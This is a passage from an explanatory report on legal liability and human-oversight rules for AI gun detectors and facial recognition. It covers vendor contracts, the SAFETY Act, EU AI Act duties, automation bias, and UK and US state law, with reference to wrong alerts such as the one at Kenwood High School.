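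The standard of proof can also prevent victims from holding anyone liable for a careless setting. Suppose a school's scanner catches 50 of every 100 hunting knives, and a more sensitive setting would have caught those and 20 more. The more sensitive setting would have stopped 40% of the knives that got through. Civil courts normally require proof that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm (a probability above 50%). No victim could meet that standard, even though the careless setting let through 20 of the 50 missed knives.

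Legal claims about advertising partly avoid this problem. If Evolv told a school that its scanners reliably detected weapons, the claim depends on whether that was true and whether the school relied on it. The Federal Trade Commission's action against Evolv shows that a regulator can pursue such claims without proving that an alert would have prevented any particular attack.

### Contracts and the SAFETY Act

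Contracts often determine who ultimately pays for a wrong alert. Software vendors commonly don't guarantee that a product will work without error, and they cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, the vendor in Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract would owe the district at most about $870,000.

The students never signed that contract, so a cap in it wouldn't normally limit what they could recover from Omnilert. An indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, could change who bears the cost. If a district had promised to cover its vendor, taxpayers would pay for the vendor's mistakes as well as the district's. A buyer should want the vendor to cover the district instead, at least for errors by anything only the vendor controls, such as its model and reviewers.

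A disclaimer can also hurt the customer who accepts it. A police force that signed a warning about unconfirmed matches can't easily claim it didn't know the risk. The sheriff's office in the Florida case is using its training agreement in a similar way.

Under the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, the Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as an anti-terrorism technology. If the product then fails in an act of terrorism, the Act limits the seller's liability to an agreed amount of insurance and bars punitive damages. The department can also certify the product, which gives the seller a defence that victims can usually defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. ZeroEyes has advertised that its gun detector holds a designation.

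The protection is narrower than such advertising might suggest, because it applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an act of terrorism took place. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts invoked the Act because its security contractor's service was certified. The department had made no such decision, and MGM later agreed to a large settlement. The Act also wouldn't protect a vendor after a false alarm like the one at Kenwood, where there was no attack.

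The Act can limit a vendor's liability for missing a terrorist, but not for sending police to an innocent student. By itself, this would give vendors a reason to worry more about false alarms. But it probably has little effect on where they set the alert threshold, because a missed school shooting would cost a company far more in lost customers than in damages.

### The records an injured person needs

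Someone whom police stopped by mistake usually knows only what happened in front of them, while the vendor, the school and the police hold nearly all the other information about the stop.

| Record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|
| The original video and the exact image in the alert | Whether a careful reviewer should have seen the error |
| Software version, threshold and confidence score | Whether the product ran as the vendor recommended |
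| The reviewer's screen, decision and time taken | How much checking the vendor really did |
| Times when each person received and opened the alert and the cancellation | Who knew, or could have known, that it was false |
| Forwarded messages, dispatch recordings and body-camera video | What officers knew before they drew their guns |
| Past alerts and their outcomes, at each stage | Whether anyone should have expected the error |
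| The contract, settings and training attendance | Who chose the routing and who had instructions |

Cameras often overwrite their footage within weeks, so a lawyer should quickly send each organisation a written demand to preserve its records. Once a case is under way, a court can order defendants to hand over relevant records, but only if those records were kept. Without attendance logs, for example, Baltimore County may be unable to prove that its principals had instructions.

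A school could give the family the image, the times and the names of the offices involved within a few days of a wrong alert, without waiting for a lawsuit. This would meet much of its duty to explain without admitting fault. Lawyers tend to advise against it because a plaintiff could use the material. Allen's family had to argue about a picture that Omnilert wouldn't release, although police had already shown it to Allen.

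The dispute about the Kenwood principal may depend on whether she read the second text message. An ordinary text often leaves a record that it was delivered, but not that it was read. The app that the inspector general wanted staff to use could record both, if the district asked for that feature.

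## Legal duties of human oversight

Legislatures can require safeguards before anyone relies on an alert system, while courts decide who pays after a wrong alert has hurt someone. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law requiring such safeguards. It reserves its strictest oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on a system's purpose, not its error rate.

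The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a gun detector in a school, the vendor would be the provider and the school district the deployer.

### What providers and deployers must do

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

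Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies generally have to assess the risks to people's rights before they first use a high-risk system, and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

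The events at Kenwood High School show a possible weakness in these duties. The district's reviewers had the power to override the software and cancelled the alert. The principal who contacted the school officer wasn't one of the reviewers, so a duty to train the overseers might not have covered her. A regulator could still argue that people don't oversee a system "effectively" if their cancellation fails to stop the response. That seems the better reading, because the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to safety and rights.

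### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Under a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, both people may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

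As with gun alerts, a second person who checks the same pictures may catch few of the first person's mistakes, because a lookalike that fools one will often fool the other.

The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A supermarket could therefore need two people to confirm a match when the police need only one, even though the police can arrest the person. The argument for the exception is reasonable on the street, where a wanted man may disappear while an officer looks for a colleague. It is much weaker when detectives search for a suspect days after a crime, because they have time to find a second person.

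The Act also bars police in those later searches from making a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. This rule might not have protected Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman wrongly arrested in a Fargo police investigation, because a detective had also compared her pictures with the bank footage. The Act's ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet might have helped her more, since the software in her case reportedly relied on such a database.

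### Live identification by police

The Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

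National law must also allow the use, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an urgent case, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

These limits have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The limits cover streets and the common areas of airports, but not border crossing points, which the Commission doesn't regard as publicly accessible.

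A European force would need to be looking for a specific person for one of the permitted reasons. The Metropolitan Police's deployments in London would be hard to fit within these limits if, as Big Brother Watch says, most of the people flagged in 2025 were not wanted for arrest.

### When the high-risk duties start

No company or police force yet has to follow the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500 reports that the recitals give late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

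Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A shopping centre that installs face recognition in November 2027 might therefore never have to follow the two-person rule. But the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance. Vendors update their models often, so regulators will have to decide when a new model counts as a significant change.

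### Does a gun detector count as high-risk?

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. A recital of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex describes a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a gun detector clearly has that purpose. But software that analyses footage from a school's existing cameras isn't normally part of a product that needs such an assessment, so its purpose alone doesn't make it high-risk.

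The second way is to appear in Annex III. Four parts of that list could plausibly cover a gun detector.

The biometrics category, as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A detector that finds a body and then looks for a gun near it does none of these. But a product could fall into this category if its vendor claims it detects "intent" from a person's movements, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include behavioural data.

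**Education** includes systems that detect forbidden behaviour by students, but only during tests. A camera in a corridor falls outside it.

The law enforcement category covers uses such as lie detectors, profiling, and assessing whether someone is likely to commit a crime. A gun detector doesn't assess a person's history or character.

**Emergency services** is the closest fit. It covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, or that dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or ambulances. Gun detection exists largely to get police to the right place sooner, and some products can call them automatically. But an ordinary alert is more like an emergency call than a decision about how to respond to one, since a dispatcher still decides whether to send anyone.

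The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading. They list police software that detects weapons, gunshots, number plates or unusual behaviour, including a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon, as generally not high-risk. Systems that warn of an emergency fall under the emergency services heading only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. The high-risk examples include wildfire software that automatically triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff.

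A camera that detects guns and identifies nobody is therefore probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the same product sends police automatically, or if a vision-language model gives a dispatcher the number of officers to send. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take such a product out of the high-risk category, because the Commission classifies systems by their purpose and treats human oversight as a legal requirement for systems already in that category.

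The Commission published these guidelines for consultation in May 2026, and they won't bind courts even once final. But Annex III is a closed list, so a court couldn't add gun detection just because it is dangerous.

There is a sensible case for leaving it out, because a scanner whose false alarm leads to a bag search shouldn't need the same paperwork as software that helps decide who goes to prison. But the Commission separates systems that analyse people from those that analyse objects, sounds or vehicles, while the harm depends on what responders do after an alert. Number-plate readers analyse only vehicles, yet an error by one led San Francisco police to point guns at Denise Green.

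### Who has to prevent automation bias

For high-risk systems, the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the party with less control over its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 places this duty on the provider, while Article 26 requires trained overseers but doesn't mention the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls how many alerts each reviewer handles, how tired they are, what training they get and whether anyone holds them to account for mistakes.

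Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers share the duty wherever they control a cause of over-reliance. This interpretation is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. Until one does, a vendor can blame a district for exhausting its reviewers, and the district can answer that the duty legally belongs to the vendor.

They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by notifying users. A warning in the manual that "users may over-rely on alerts" would not reduce the bias, so they think it would fall short of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective.

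Proving a breach would be difficult. A reviewer who confirms a gun alert triggered by an umbrella may have trusted the software too much, or may just have poor eyesight. Laux and Ruschemeier write that a single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment afterwards would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as the time a reviewer spent on each alert. They add that some fields have no agreed standard for a correct decision. For example, an employer and a vendor may measure fairness in hiring differently. This is less of a problem for gun alerts, since police often find out what the object was.

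A provider that fears a penalty only for automation bias may design screens that encourage people to reject the software's output too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may deliberately tolerate some human error to keep decisions with people. With gun alerts, this would mean that reviewers sometimes dismiss real guns.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence contradicts. People follow bad advice and override good advice, even when rules tell them to use their judgement.

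Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm that it might otherwise have rejected, because having a person check the results makes the algorithm seem legitimate without making it safer. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

The history of gun detection gives Green's argument some support. Vendors answer concerns about false alarms by pointing to their reviewers, and Baltimore County's superintendent described human verification as the safeguard after it had failed to stop an armed response. But the claim that people can't provide effective oversight is too broad. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out most of what the software flagged in Baltimore County, and the district's staff correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert. Much of the research behind Green's argument concerns predictions that nobody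 can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a reviewer can often see from the image that a flagged object is an umbrella.

The best reply to Green is that oversight can be tested and funded like any other safeguard. For example, a regulator could show a reviewer 100 blurry pictures of harmless objects, with the software's "gun" label on a random half. This would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds a picture. If the reviewer confirms a gun in 30 of the 50 labelled pictures but only 15 of the other 50, the label has probably influenced them, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

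Funding is also easy to check. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. A district that pays for only two can't always have a dedicated reviewer on duty, even if its policy requires one. It could pay a vendor whose reviewers are shared among several customers, but it should then ask how many alerts each reviewer handles.

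Green would accept part of this reply. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must show evidence that its form of oversight works and then win public approval. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when the reviewers do badly. Unless the agency then has to fix the problem or stop using the system, oversight is not a real safeguard and Green's criticism stands. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum level of reviewer performance. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to draw on current research into automation bias, and those standards would be a natural place to set that minimum.

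### The United Kingdom

Britain is outside the EU and has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Police there have instead used live facial recognition under their common-law powers, official guidance, and data protection, equality and human rights law.

The leading case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of facial recognition unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It relied partly on the fact that people checked every match before anyone acted. The judges said this wasn't enough to meet its equality duty, because people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces. That part of the ruling is close to Green's view, since it required the force to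 investigate the software itself.

In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a specific legal framework for police use of facial recognition, other biometrics and "similar technologies". Such a law might cover gun detectors if Parliament defined "similar technologies" broadly.

In its January 2026 White Paper on policing, the government promised Police.AI, a national framework for consistent and ethical use of AI, according to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). CMS, a law firm, expects it to lead to demands for human oversight and audits, but a White Paper doesn't create legal duties.

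CMS gives an example of why police might need legal duties of oversight. West Midlands Police used AI to help make the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match against Aston Villa, though they first denied using it. The material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Anyone could have caught the mistake by looking up the fixture, so a rule requiring someone to check each fact against another source would have helped more than a general reminder about automation bias.

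### State laws in the United States

Some American states, much like the EU, regulate face recognition but not software that detects guns without identifying anyone. New York's education department banned facial recognition in schools in 2023. Under a Maryland law that took effect in 2024, a face match can't be the only basis for probable cause.

State laws have had more influence on which gun detector a school buys. Jacobs reports that several states where ZeroEyes has registered lobbyists have passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved vendor. In 2024, Kansas lawmakers drafted a grant programme that would fund only patented software that was in use in at least 30 states and had a federal anti-terrorism designation. The Associated Press reported that only ZeroEyes met all the conditions.

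A state has good reason to avoid untested products, as the failed trial at Hempfield Area High School shows. But conditions based on patents or the number of states using a product don't measure how often the software misses a gun or sends police to an innocent student, because a patent shows that an invention is new and the number of states reflects sales. These conditions also exclude competitors that might make fewer of these errors, and they weaken the approved vendor's incentive to improve.

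Lawmakers who write such detailed conditions could also require vendors and schools to publish their alert data. Seminole County, Florida, pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription, but officials wouldn't tell reporters whether it had ever stopped a real threat, according to Jacobs. One parent asked for statistics after the clarinet lockdown. Baltimore County's figures became public largely because an inspector general investigated.

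Each year a district could publish a short, useful report of how many images the software flagged, how many alerts passed each review, how often police came and what they found. Vendors may object that publishing data helps attackers. That is a fair reason to keep camera positions secret, but annual totals wouldn't reveal them.

### Which rules would cover a false gun alert?

Most of these rules wouldn't apply to an alert like the one at Kenwood, even if it had happened where they are in force.

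| Rule | Would it cover the alert? |
|---|---|
| EU limits on live identification by police | No, because the software identified nobody |
| EU oversight duties for high-risk systems | Probably not, unless the product itself decides when or where to send police |
| EU duty on AI literacy | Probably, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems |
| EU and UK data protection law | Partly: the school would probably have to assess the risks of monitoring students |
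| UK and Maryland rules on facial recognition | No |
| State purchasing rules | Only when the school chooses a product |

The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. As originally written, it required organisations to make sure staff who deal with an AI system understand it well enough. A European school might therefore have to teach its principal what an alert, and perhaps a cancellation, means, although the duty doesn't prescribe any particular training.

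At Kenwood, the police had to follow the constitutional limits on stops and searches, and the school district had its own protocol. Only the protocol dealt with who could act on a cancelled alert, and it was unclear.
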